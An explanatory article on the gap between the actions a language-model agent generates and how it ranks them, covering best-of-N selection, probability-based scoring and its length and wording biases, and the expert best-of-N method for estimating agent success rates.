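# Why models that generate good actions can still rank poor ones higher: the generation-ranking gap in agent evaluations

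## Generating, ranking and selecting an agent's next action

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works as an agent when other software runs the commands it writes and returns the results, which the model reads before writing the next command. Developers use such agents to repair code, process data and run computer systems. Because a model generates text partly at random, it can propose several different next steps, or candidate actions, for the same situation. The useful one is often among them, but the model may rank a weaker one above it. The generation-ranking gap is how much worse the model's top-ranked candidate is than the best one it generated.

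Because of this gap, evaluators who look only at what an agent usually does will underestimate what it could do if a better judge chose among its candidate actions. They will overestimate what it does on its own if they go by its best samples.

### One step, with one action and with several

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message, and a single request can take hundreds of calls. The accumulated text is the agent's history, and each new action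 depends on all of it.

The randomness comes from how the model's text is sampled. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token (word piece) it could write next, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Given the same history twice, the model may propose reading a file the first time and running the tests the second. An ordinary agent executes whichever action the model proposes. This can cause problems because a bad command, such as one that installs the wrong package or makes a careless edit, changes the environment for all later steps.

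*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) adds a selection step before each action is executed. Its program samples N candidate actions from the model, all from the same history, and a selector picks one to send to the harness. The rest are discarded. The result of the executed action joins the history, and the next step starts with a fresh set of candidates. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) independently studies essentially the same procedure. Best-of-N means sampling N candidates and keeping the one a selector picks. Many earlier systems applied it to trajectories, or complete attempts at a task, which requires N separate copies of the environment. Choosing before execution requires only one copy, which matters when an agent works on someone's own computer and no other copies exist.

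The selector can be a person, a formula, a stronger model or the generator (the model that proposed the candidates). Selection by the generator is called self-ranking. Even when a model ranks its own candidates in Mid-Harness, it receives the task, the history and the proposed commands, but not the reasoning it wrote before proposing them.

In one example from Kang and colleagues, an agent had to repair a web application without touching its test files, and the test runner was rejecting one of those files with a numbered error. The model generated eight candidate actions. One wrote a new configuration file but never connected it to the test runner. Another edited the right file but used an option that filters by file path, not by error number. A third used the option that switches off that particular error, and was the only one of the eight to make the repair directly. The same model, acting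 as selector, picked the third, and the tests passed. Its stated reasons were partly wrong, since it called the file-path option invalid.

### Three orderings of the same candidates

Any set of candidates has at least three orderings, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

There are three ways to rank an agent's candidate actions. The first is by the model's probability for each candidate, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to the candidate's tokens and can be calculated without prompting the model again. The second is by the model's stated judgement, obtained by showing it the candidates and asking it to pick the best or score each one. The third is by how much each action would actually help, which is the ranking that matters for the task.

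For tasks that end in success or failure, Bhandari and colleagues define the value of an action as the probability that the agent eventually solves the task if it takes that action now and then continues in its usual way. They also prove that selection does not lower the agent's expected success as long as the chosen actions have, on average, at least the value of the generator's ordinary actions. This average covers the situations that the agent reaches when it uses the selector. The selector therefore doesn't have to find the best candidate, and it can even choose badly in some situations if it makes up for that in others.

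Rankings based on token probabilities can differ widely from models' explicit judgements. *STRIVE* (2026) tested this on sentences, not on agents. Models had to choose which of four possible doers of an action matched a given label for how well the doer fitted the event. The best probability-based method, which used a 30-billion-parameter model, scored ten percentage points below the weakest model that gave a judgement, which had only 4 billion parameters. The simplest probability-based method did poorly partly because it favoured common words such as "doctor", whether or not a doctor suited the event. Agents' commands also contain common and uncommon words, so word frequency may affect their ranking too, but *STRIVE* did not measure that effect.

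A model can also misjudge which action will help. In another of Kang and colleagues' cases, the agent had to write a program that replaced each group of equivalent names with the alphabetically first one, but the task's worked example contradicted this rule. Two candidate actions investigated the contradiction. A third rewrote the program around a guess that would fit the example. The model, acting as selector, scored the rewrite 6 to 2 against one investigation and 8 to 3 against the other. Its stated reason was that the rewrite made progress while the investigations only produced observations. The guess was wrong, and the run failed on one test out of twelve.

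Even so, nobody knows whether either investigation would have saved the run, because nobody carried them out. For the same reason, we mostly can't observe how candidate actions rank by how much they would actually help. Kang and colleagues had no ground-truth labels for individual actions, so they inferred that good candidates were present from how much more often the agent succeeded when a much stronger model chose among them.

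### Coverage, chance and the fraction recovered

A small calculation shows how much room a selector has. Suppose that each candidate is either good or bad, that each is good with chance p = 0.2 independently of the others, and that the model produces N = 8. All eight are bad with probability 0.8^8 ≈ 0.17. Coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is good, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 0.83.

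A selector that picks at random succeeds 20% of the time, the same as if the model had produced a single action. A perfect judge, called an oracle selector, succeeds 83% of the time. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) points out that coverage is an upper bound on the success rate of any selector that must choose from a fixed set, whether or not the candidates are independent.

The formula is less reliable because p varies from one situation to the next. If p is 0.4 in half of all situations and zero in the other half, the average is still 0.2, but coverage with eight candidates drops to about 0.49, and more samples cannot raise it above 0.5. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call the situations where p is zero blind spots. In their main experiment, on 500 software repair tasks, going from eight attempts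 per task to sixteen raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

To place a real selector between chance and the ceiling, divide what it gained by what it could have gained:

fraction recovered = (selected − random) / (oracle − random).

A selector that picks a good action 45% of the time in the example recovers (0.45 − 0.20) / (0.83 − 0.20) ≈ 0.40 of the possible gain over a random pick. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use the same measure but replace the random pick with the success rate of a single attempt, which is equal in expectation. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the repair tasks in one attempt. With eight attempts per task and a selector, it solved 76.4%. Coverage was 79.0%, so the selector recovered 9.4 of 12.0 points, or 78%. However, it was choosing between finished repairs rather than single steps towards one.

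The oracle figure can badly mislead for single steps. Suppose eight candidate actions each leave the agent with a 20% chance of finishing the task. If the agent plays each one out once, at least one run will succeed 83% of the time. An evaluator who counts that as coverage will report a large gap between generation and ranking, even though no candidate is better than another. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model* (2026) examined four robot-control models that predict the future along with their actions, and found that an oracle based on one continuation per candidate mostly reflected luck in the continuation. It corrected for this by playing each candidate out a second time and scoring the apparent winner on the new run. In the example above, this correction lowers the figure to 20%.

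The gap between oracle and random selection can also widen because random picks get worse. When *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), another robotics study, deliberately chose candidates that lay further apart, random picks succeeded less often and oracle success did not rise. Variety helps a selector only where it produces candidates that differ in outcome. For these reasons, the fraction recovered is best read alongside the three success rates used to calculate it.

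### Three claims of different strength

"The model cannot rank its own actions" can mean several things. The worked example separates them.

| Selector | Picks a good action | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 83% | 1 |
| Informative but imperfect | 45% | 0.40 |
| Random pick | 20% | 0 |
| Misleading | 15% | −0.08 |

The weakest claim is that the ranking sometimes misses the best candidate. This is true whenever the fraction is below 1, which covers nearly every selector, including very useful ones. The selector in the second row more than doubles the agent's success at this step but still falls 38 points short of a perfect selector.

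A stronger claim is that the ranking is no better than chance, which would make the fraction zero. A high success rate does not refute this claim. Sunkaraneni and colleagues construct a case in which all actions but one are sound and the selector has no information about which one is bad. With ten possible actions, the selector succeeds 90% of the time, the same rate as a random pick. Testing the claim requires comparing the selector with a random choice from the same candidates, or at least with the agent's ordinary single action.

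The strongest claim is that the ranking systematically puts worse candidates first. In that case the fraction is negative, and the agent would do better without a selector. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found cases where a selector whose signal was misaligned with correctness lowered performance. But a figure slightly below the baseline is weak evidence of systematic misranking. In one of Kang and colleagues' settings, an agent solved 49.3% with self-ranking and 50.0% without it, a difference of two runs in 294.

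The boundary at zero matters in practice because repetition amplifies a selector's signal, whether positive or negative. If a selector picks the better of two actions 55% of the time, the majority of 101 independent votes will be right about 84% of the time. At 50%, extra votes add nothing, and at 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption when one model answers the same question repeatedly, and Tomihari and Ichikawa warn that repeated judgements may be dependent.

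### Is checking easier than producing?

Most people expect the fraction recovered to be high, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A sudoku takes perhaps an hour to solve, but a completed one takes a minute to check. *The P vs NP problem* and Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* both start from this example. The difference is greater for factorisation. Anyone can confirm that 13 × 17 = 221, but finding the two prime factors of a number hundreds of digits long is practically impossible, and *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that internet security depends on this. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and the P ≠ NP conjecture is that some of these problems can't be solved quickly.

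There is evidence of the same asymmetry in language models. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could supply it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proposes that checking a solution to a reasoning problem is easier because it means testing the steps of a given chain of deductions, while producing a solution means discovering the whole chain. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the asymmetry as the working premise of best-of-N.

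Judging an answer is not always easier than generating one. Multiplying two primes is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is hard. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too, and a judge that accepts both answers cannot rank them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites work in which models were better at writing the expected results of software tests than at telling which expected results were correct. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training that improved generation brought no corresponding gain in self-verification.

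Judging a proposed action differs from checking a sudoku in a more basic way. A completed grid contains everything needed to check it, but a command's worth depends on what it will do to files and processes that the selector sees only in part, and on what the agent does afterwards. The selector therefore has to predict these outcomes. Kang and colleagues consider it a central challenge to judge an action's effect in the current environment without executing it.

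In one example, the task required a web service to keep running on port 9090. One candidate command first killed every process whose command line contained "9090", then started the service. Because the command itself contained "9090", it could kill itself before starting the service. A 9-billion-parameter model specially trained for judging identified the search as broad but still scored this command 7 and the alternative 5. A much stronger model scored them 2 and 9. Finding the fault requires working through what the command would do when run, which takes much the same knowledge as writing a correct one.

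A selector can discard some bad actions, such as a malformed tool call or an exact repeat of a command that has just failed, without predicting their consequences. Even a selector that predicts consequences poorly may therefore do better than choosing at random.

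## Ranking candidates by the model's own probability

Ranking candidate actions by the probabilities that the model gave to their tokens takes the least compute of any ranking method. Evaluators can use this ranking to sort a long list of candidates before a person reads it. The ranking carries some information about quality, but it directly measures how likely the model was to write each text.

### From tokens to a joint probability

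The joint probability of a candidate is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the history and on the tokens already written. For a candidate a of T tokens and a history h,

p(a | h) = p(a₁ | h) × p(a₂ | h, a₁) × … × p(a_T | h, a₁, …, a_{T−1}).

A command of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a joint probability of 0.36. In practice, software adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the same ranking and avoids extremely small numbers.

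If the software samples from these same probabilities, the model will write exactly this command 36% of the time. Ranking by joint probability therefore means ranking by how often the model would write each text. Suppose the model writes the useful command in 2% of samples and an ordinary one in 30%. A hundred samples will include the useful command at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, but the useful command will still rank below the ordinary one. Drawing more samples makes the useful command more likely to appear but doesn't change that order.

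A correct answer can be worded in an unusual way. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of a question asking what you call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, but a model is more likely to write "heart attack" because it is the more common expression.

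Common answers are often correct. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) raised the joint probabilities of whole texts to a power, which makes likely texts even likelier, and sampled from the result. On reasoning problems attempted once, this matched and sometimes beat reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and it required no training. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) recreated most of the gain by keeping likely texts. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model, solved 39.0% of the competition problems in the MATH500 test with ordinary sampling, and 70.0% when the software repeatedly kept its likeliest partial solutions. Much of this gain came from making likely tokens likelier one at a time, which alone raised the figure to 63.1%.

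*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that sharpening has limits on the harder AIME competition. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.75% of the 2025 problems when sampling from the sharpened probabilities, barely more than the 13.33% it solved by always choosing the most likely token. Reinforcement learning did better by roughly 5 to 14 points across the combinations of model and test. Probability seems to help most when a model's usual approach is right and its errors are scattered, but it can't help when the model rarely takes the good approach.

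### Length

Each extra token multiplies the joint probability by at most 1, so long candidates tend to rank below short ones. In this example, the model gave every token in the long action a higher probability than any token in the short one, but the short action still ranks first.

| Candidate | Tokens | Probability of each token | Joint probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short action | 20 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
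| Long action | 60 | 0.95 | 0.046 | 0.95 |

Ranking by joint probability tends to favour short actions. This matters for agents because a command that lists a folder takes a few tokens, while one that writes a corrected file can take hundreds. Even if each token has a probability of 0.99, a 500-token edit has a joint probability of only about 0.007. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base to favour texts with high joint probability, its answers became overly short.

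The usual correction is length normalisation, which divides the summed log-probabilities by a power of the length:

score(a) = (1 / T^α) × Σₜ log p(aₜ | h, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

This is the logarithm of the joint probability when α = 0 and the average log-probability per token when α = 1. The average ranks candidates in the same order as the geometric mean in the table. Perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, is one divided by that geometric mean. In Talwar and colleagues' tests, choosing the Qwen base model's answers by average log-probability instead of the sum raised accuracy on MATH500 from 62.6% to 67.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 32.2% with either rule.

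Normalisation can overcorrect. *LBR* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, traces the problem to treating all tokens as equally informative. Many tokens are nearly certain once the model has written the ones before them. Suppose a command starts with four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, which gives a geometric mean of 0.5. If the model then copies a 20-token file path from the history at 0.99 per token, the mean rises to 0.88, although the first four tokens are no more probable than before.

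In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured related effects in five models. Digits, symbols and punctuation had higher average certainty than ordinary words, and later pieces of a word had higher certainty than its first piece. Agents' commands contain many such tokens.

The unit of length also affects the ranking. *Under the Influence* (2026), which compared the probabilities models give to pairs of sentences, found that normalisation replaces the bias towards short texts with a bias that depends on how words split into tokens. For instance, "himself" took two tokens, while the other reflexive pronouns took one. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that normalising by characters instead of tokens often improved results on two multiple-choice tests, though not for every training method.

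### One action in many wordings

Different wordings of the same answer also compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with "computer" and "PC". The same problem affects commands such as `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl`, which do exactly the same thing. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to listing a folder's files, spread evenly over six equivalent commands, and 20% to a single command that deletes them. Each listing command gets only 10%, so the deletion command ranks first even though the model is three times as likely to list the files as to delete them.

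The remedy is to add up the probabilities of equivalent actions and rank the groups. If G is a set of equivalent actions,

P(G | h) = Σ p(a | h), summed over every a in G.

Someone must decide which actions are equivalent, which is easy for reordered options and hard for two different edits to a program. Software also cannot list every possible wording. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that unlisted wordings cannot change the top-ranked option if all texts outside the list of options have less total probability than that option's lead over the second.

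Sampling repeatedly and counting votes can estimate the probability of a group of equivalent actions, but only if votes for those actions are counted together. In *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) sampled five Bash commands per task and counted exact matches. No command had a majority in 86% of cases.

### Generic and repeated text

Short, generic responses can score well without doing what the user asked. In one of Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model had to write an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. A brief email with only a few placeholders had a higher probability than one that followed the instruction. Their simplest correction subtracts how likely the text would be without the request x:

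corrected score = log p(a | x) − log p(a).

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A random ranking gets 0.5. For Gemma-2-9B on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the correction raised AUROC from 0.575 to 0.810. For a larger Gemma model on Python exercises, AUROC rose from 0.657 to 0.729. To make the exercises hard to rank by raw probability, they put the variable names of every correct solution in capitals, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary code.

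Repetition also raises probability. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) found in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that ranking by low perplexity favoured responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had repeated itself or stopped early. An agent's earlier commands are easier to predict because they appear in its history, so ranking by probability may favour repeating a step that has just failed.

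### Reasoning before the action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the user often cannot see it. An action's true probability then depends on every line of reasoning r that could lead to it:

p(a | h) = Σᵣ p(r | h) × p(a | h, r).

This sum has far too many terms to calculate. It is easy to compute p(a | h, r) for the reasoning the model actually wrote, but this mostly measures how predictable the action is once the model has settled on it. Suppose the model decides to run the tests in 90% of its reasoning texts, and then writes the test command with probability 0.95. In the other 10%, it decides to reinstall a package, and then writes that command with probability 0.99. The true probability is about 0.86 for the test command and 0.10 for the reinstall command, but the reinstall command scores higher when each is scored after its own reasoning.

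When a model reasons before acting, researchers score its actions in different ways. *LUMOS* (2026) calculates an answer's probability over the question, reasoning and answer joined into one sequence. Wang and colleagues scored only the action's tokens, not those of the reasoning. Another way is to estimate the action's probability directly by sampling many lines of reasoning and averaging over them, but this takes a lot of computation and is still unreliable for rare actions.

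Some companies also withhold token probabilities. To work around this, Wang and colleagues used a smaller open model to score GPT-4's actions, and this method beat voting by up to four points on a shopping task. However, the ranking reflects the smaller model's probabilities rather than GPT-4's.

### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song proposed self-certainty, which uses the model's probabilities for all possible tokens at each position, not just for the token it wrote. If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary,

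self-certainty(a) = −(1 / (T × V)) × Σₜ Σⱼ log(V × p(j | h, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)),

where j runs over the vocabulary. The score is zero if the model considers every token equally likely, and rises as the probability concentrates on a few. With a vocabulary of four, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. In their data, average log-probability favoured long responses, while self-certainty hardly varied with length.

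In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each problem in the MATH test set. The first usable answer was right 49.1% of the time, the one with the highest self-certainty 56.7%, and the most common one 63.4%. Weighting the vote by self-certainty, so that the answer ranked r-th of N got (N − r + 1)^p votes, raised accuracy slightly, to 64.1% at p = 1.2. Voting works only when answers match, and in code generation every sample may be different. There, Kang, Zhao and Song found that choosing by self-certainty still beat always writing the most likely token.

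To select an agent's action, a score has to separate candidates for the same situation, and the model's own probabilities provide only a weak signal for this. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on mathematics and science questions. In comparisons of correct and incorrect responses to the same question, self-certainty had an average AUROC of 0.615, and a score based on the most likely token at each position had 0.528. Self-certainty better predicted which questions a model would answer well, scoring 0.733 on a comparable measure. Mixing responses from different questions can hide the weakness. Another of their certainty scores reached 0.80 on the mixed pairs but only 0.58 on pairs from the same question.

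*Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) argues that scores based on the model's own probability mainly track fluent writing. Kim and Kim shuffled the reasoning steps in ten sampled responses per question, recalculated the scores and selected again. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, 95.6% of the selected responses were correct both before and after shuffling, but with so many correct responses, even a poor selector would do well. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, shuffling reduced accuracy from 52.0% to 44.4%, which suggests that the scores reflect some of the reasoning's structure.

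### Results on agents

Despite these distortions, probability can improve an agent's choices. Wang and colleagues had CodeLlama-34B generate ten candidates, then selected one by either its average or its lowest token probability.

| Task | Single sample | Majority vote | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash commands | 27.1% | 28.7% | 30.0% |
| Simulated online shopping | 16.0% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
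| Household text game | 18.7% | 20.5% | 25.2% |

The household agent chose at every step, while the shopping agent chose among longer sequences of actions. The Bash gain is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The formula used to compute the probability also made a large difference. In a small preliminary shopping test with the same model, ranking by the geometric mean gave 16.7% success, and ranking by the lowest token probability gave 33.0%. An evaluator who reports that probability ranking works or fails should therefore state which formula was used.

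### RankAlign: probability against stated judgement

The same model can rank candidates by probability and answer yes or no when asked whether each one is right. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) call these two roles the generator and the validator, and study how closely their scores agree. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave "fruit" as the most likely continuation of a sentence about what olives are, but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

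Earlier work counted how often a model accepts the answers it generates. *RankAlign* instead defines the generator-validator gap by the correlation between the two scores over many answers, including ones the model would rarely write. Each score is a log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

generator score = log[p(A) / (1 − p(A))]

validator score = log[p(Yes) / p(No)].

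Here A is only the first token of the answer, so the definition avoids the length problem but leaves out any later tokens. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The four tasks were naming the category a thing belongs to, judging whether one word can replace another in a sentence, predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA), and answering trivia questions (TriviaQA). The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B on all four, and the instruction-trained version of Llama on word replacement and trivia.

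To close the gap, they drew pairs of question-and-answer examples whose generator probabilities clearly differed. They then trained the validator to give "Yes" a higher probability for the example that the generator found likelier. For a likelier example w and a less likely one l, training minimises

−log σ(β × [log p(Yes | w) − log p(Yes | l)]),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. They also tried the reverse, training the generator to follow the validator's ranking.

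The abstract reports that *RankAlign* closes the gap by 31.8% on average. The results section describes the same figure as an average gain of 31.8 points in correlation, on a scale where 100 is perfect. It is therefore not a share of the original gap. On the category task, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94, a gain of 18 points that removed about three-quarters of the distance to perfect agreement. Training the validator to follow the generator worked better than the reverse on every task:

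| Task, Gemma-2-2B | Before training | Validator follows generator | Generator follows validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Word replacement | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| LAMBADA | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

### Which signal holds more information?

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues suggest that the validator's ranking contains too little information to reshape the generator's probabilities. They hypothesise that the generator is better calibrated (its probabilities more closely match how often it is right) because it works more like the original text-prediction model. They did not test this explanation directly.

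The accuracy results complicate this, because two signals can come to agree when the better one becomes more like the worse one. On the category task, training Gemma's validator to follow the generator lowered the validator's AUROC from 0.970 to 0.935. Training the generator to follow the validator raised the generator's accuracy from 83.7% to 90.2%, and the validator's AUROC fell only to 0.956. The generator evidently learned from the validator, even though the two ended up agreeing less closely than under the first method.

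Training also made some validators more likely to answer "No". On TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B accepted every correct answer before training but only 5% of them afterwards. The instruction-trained version's acceptance rate fell from 64.3% to zero. A selector could still work after such a shift because it uses only the order of the scores, but a yes-or-no checker would reject correct answers.

*RankAlign* also calculated its correlations across different questions, and its LAMBADA and TriviaQA data contained only correct answers. High agreement on those tasks may mean that both scores are higher on easy questions, not that they would rank the candidates for one question in the same order. Zhou and colleagues found that this distinction between comparing across questions and within one question matters a lot for self-certainty.

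Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared only answers to the same question, corrected for how common each text was, and trained the generator to follow the validator. They chose tasks where validators were already stronger. On the Python exercises, Gemma-4-31B's generator AUROC rose from 0.729 to 0.942, and its validator also became more accurate. Some of the generator's gain came from the correct answers in the training data, since ordinary training on those answers reached 0.845.

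Neither signal is better on every task. In *STRIVE*'s sentence test, stated judgement was much more accurate than probability. On Wang and colleagues' Bash tasks, selection by token probability succeeded 30.0% of the time and selection by the model's stated confidence 27.6%, a difference within the variation between runs. Choosing between them for an agent therefore requires testing both on the same candidate actions and checking which choices lead to completed tasks.

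## Expert best-of-N: a specialist chooses among the model's actions

In expert best-of-N, the model writes several candidate actions at every step of a task, and a human specialist chooses the one that the agent carries out. If the agent completes the task, evaluators know that the model could generate the actions the task required. They can also see how the model ranked each chosen action.

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2024 for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as attacking computer systems. Even a small chance of success matters in these evaluations, but measuring it directly takes many runs. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators need 10,000 runs on average to see one success, and a single run can take hours. The researchers wanted to guide the agent through the task a few times, measure how much help it needed, and use that to calculate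 how often it would succeed alone. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested this calculation on tasks with known success rates and found that its estimates were far too low on most of them.

### The procedure

Each time the agent has to act, the evaluators go through the same steps:

1. The software samples N completions from the model, all from the same history.
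2. It sorts them by joint probability, with the most probable first.
3. The expert reads down the list and takes the first one that they believe will make progress towards the goal.
4. The evaluators record its index i, counting from 1, and the agent carries it out.

The original method also removes duplicates before sorting. Otherwise, copies of a common but useless command could fill the first ten places and make the useful one seem to rank much lower than it did.

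An index of 1 means the expert accepted the model's most probable candidate, while an index of 6 means the expert passed over five candidates that the model had ranked higher. If the expert judged all six correctly, the second case is an example of the generation-ranking gap at a single step.

The index is a rough measure of the gap. The expert stops at the first acceptable candidate, so a better one further down the list may go unseen. When Bhandari and colleagues replaced the expert with a model, they asked it for the candidate most likely to make progress, which requires reading the whole list. Joint probability also favours short and common texts, so a long but useful edit may get a high index even if the same model would have picked it when asked.

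### From an index to a success probability

The method measures the expert's help in bits, the unit of information theory. Learning that something with probability q has happened gives −log₂ q bits of information. The result of a coin toss gives one bit, and a one-in-eight event gives three. To apply this to the expert's choice, the method needs a probability for each index before the expert has chosen. It assumes

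q(i) = 1 / (i(i + 1)),

which gives 1/2 for the first candidate, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These are proper probabilities because they add up to 1 over an endless list. Each term equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so in the sum everything cancels except 1 − 1/(N + 1), which approaches 1 as N grows. With 16 candidates, the sum is 16/17, or about 0.94.

The cost of a choice in bits is therefore

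cost(i) = −log₂ q(i) = log₂(i(i + 1)).

| Index of the chosen action | Assumed probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1/72 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 1/272 | 8.1 |

Højmark and colleagues consider this a reasonable choice in some respects. Taking a candidate that the model ranked lower counts as more help, but the amount of help counted rises more slowly than it would under the alternative 1/2^i, which gives the sixteenth candidate a probability of 1 in 65,536.

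To estimate how often the agent would succeed alone, the method adds up the bits from all k steps and converts the total back into a probability, 2^(−bits). This is the same as multiplying the assumed probabilities:

estimated success = 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(i_k(i_k + 1)).

If the expert takes the first, third and second candidates in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or about 0.007.

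The model's probabilities affect this formula only by setting the order of the list. A first-ranked action counts as 1/2 whether the model writes it 99% of the time or 5%.

### The test on ten tasks

The ten tasks involved using a terminal, running Python code and solving logic and mathematics problems. Several came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. GPT-3.5 attempted four of the tasks and GPT-4o the other six. Both models are now far behind the best ones, but the test mainly evaluates the formula.

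For each task, Højmark and colleagues ran the agent unaided 100 times and took the share of correct final answers as its success rate. They also ran it three times with an expert, who chose among 16 completions at each step. The table gives eight of the ten results.

| Task | Model | Success rate, unaided | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program, run it, modify it again | GPT-3.5 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
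| Debug a script and use its output | GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.017 |
| Write a chain of scripts on the Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.138 |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.004 |
| Calculate quantities of freon | GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.002 |
| Analyse food sales in a data file | GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.055 |
| Submit 1, double it, submit that, and so on | GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.004 |

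All ten estimates were too low. For the freon task, the measured rate was about 450 times the estimate. The estimates also did not rank the tasks correctly by difficulty. GPT-3.5 solved the program-modifying task in 3 of 100 runs and the doubling task in 96, but the estimate for the program-modifying task was twice the estimate for the doubling task. Over all ten tasks, the rank correlation between estimates and success rates was about 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

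The researchers left failed guided runs out of the average, because a success probability of zero would correspond to an infinite number of bits. Leaving out these zeros can only raise the average, so it cannot explain the low estimates. It also means that the estimates don't reflect how often an agent failed even with an expert choosing.

Each task had only three guided runs, and another expert might have accepted different candidates. Still, random variation would be unlikely to push all ten estimates in the same direction.

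A better defence of the method is that it was designed for tasks a model almost never solves, while nine of these ten had success rates of at least 25%. On the one hard task, the estimate of 0.8% may not be far off, since three successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to over 8%. But a single task can't show whether the formula works for rare successes.

A method that needs no expert estimated success rates much more accurately on these tasks. It divides a task into milestones, estimates the chance of passing each one from 100 samples that start from a successful attempt at the previous milestone, and multiplies these chances. The milestone estimates differed from the unaided success rates by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.55 for expert best-of-N. They were also usually too low, because agents sometimes reached the right answer without passing every milestone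 in order. However, expert best-of-N can handle tasks without natural milestones.

### Low estimates without bad ranking

The doubling task had eight milestones, each requiring the model to submit a number. GPT-3.5 completed the task 96% of the time, so it must have got each step right about 99.5% of the time on average. The estimate was 0.004.

If the expert took the first candidate at all eight steps, each step contributed the highest factor that the formula allows, 1/2, and the result is

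(1/2)⁸ = 1/256 ≈ 0.004.

This matches the published estimate. The simplest explanation, for a task this easy, is that the expert always took the first candidate. That is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues report only the average estimate for each task, and other combinations of indexes could round to the same figure. If the inference is right, the model's ranking was as good as the method can record, and the estimate was still about 240 times too low.

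A low estimate therefore does not prove that a model ranks its actions badly. The freon task's estimate of 0.002 could come from nine steps at which the expert took the first candidate each time, since (1/2)⁹ ≈ 0.002. It could also come from three steps with indexes 1, 3 and 4, since 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/20 is also about 0.002. The ranking would be excellent in the first case and poor in the second. To judge ranking, evaluators need the number of steps and the index chosen at each one.

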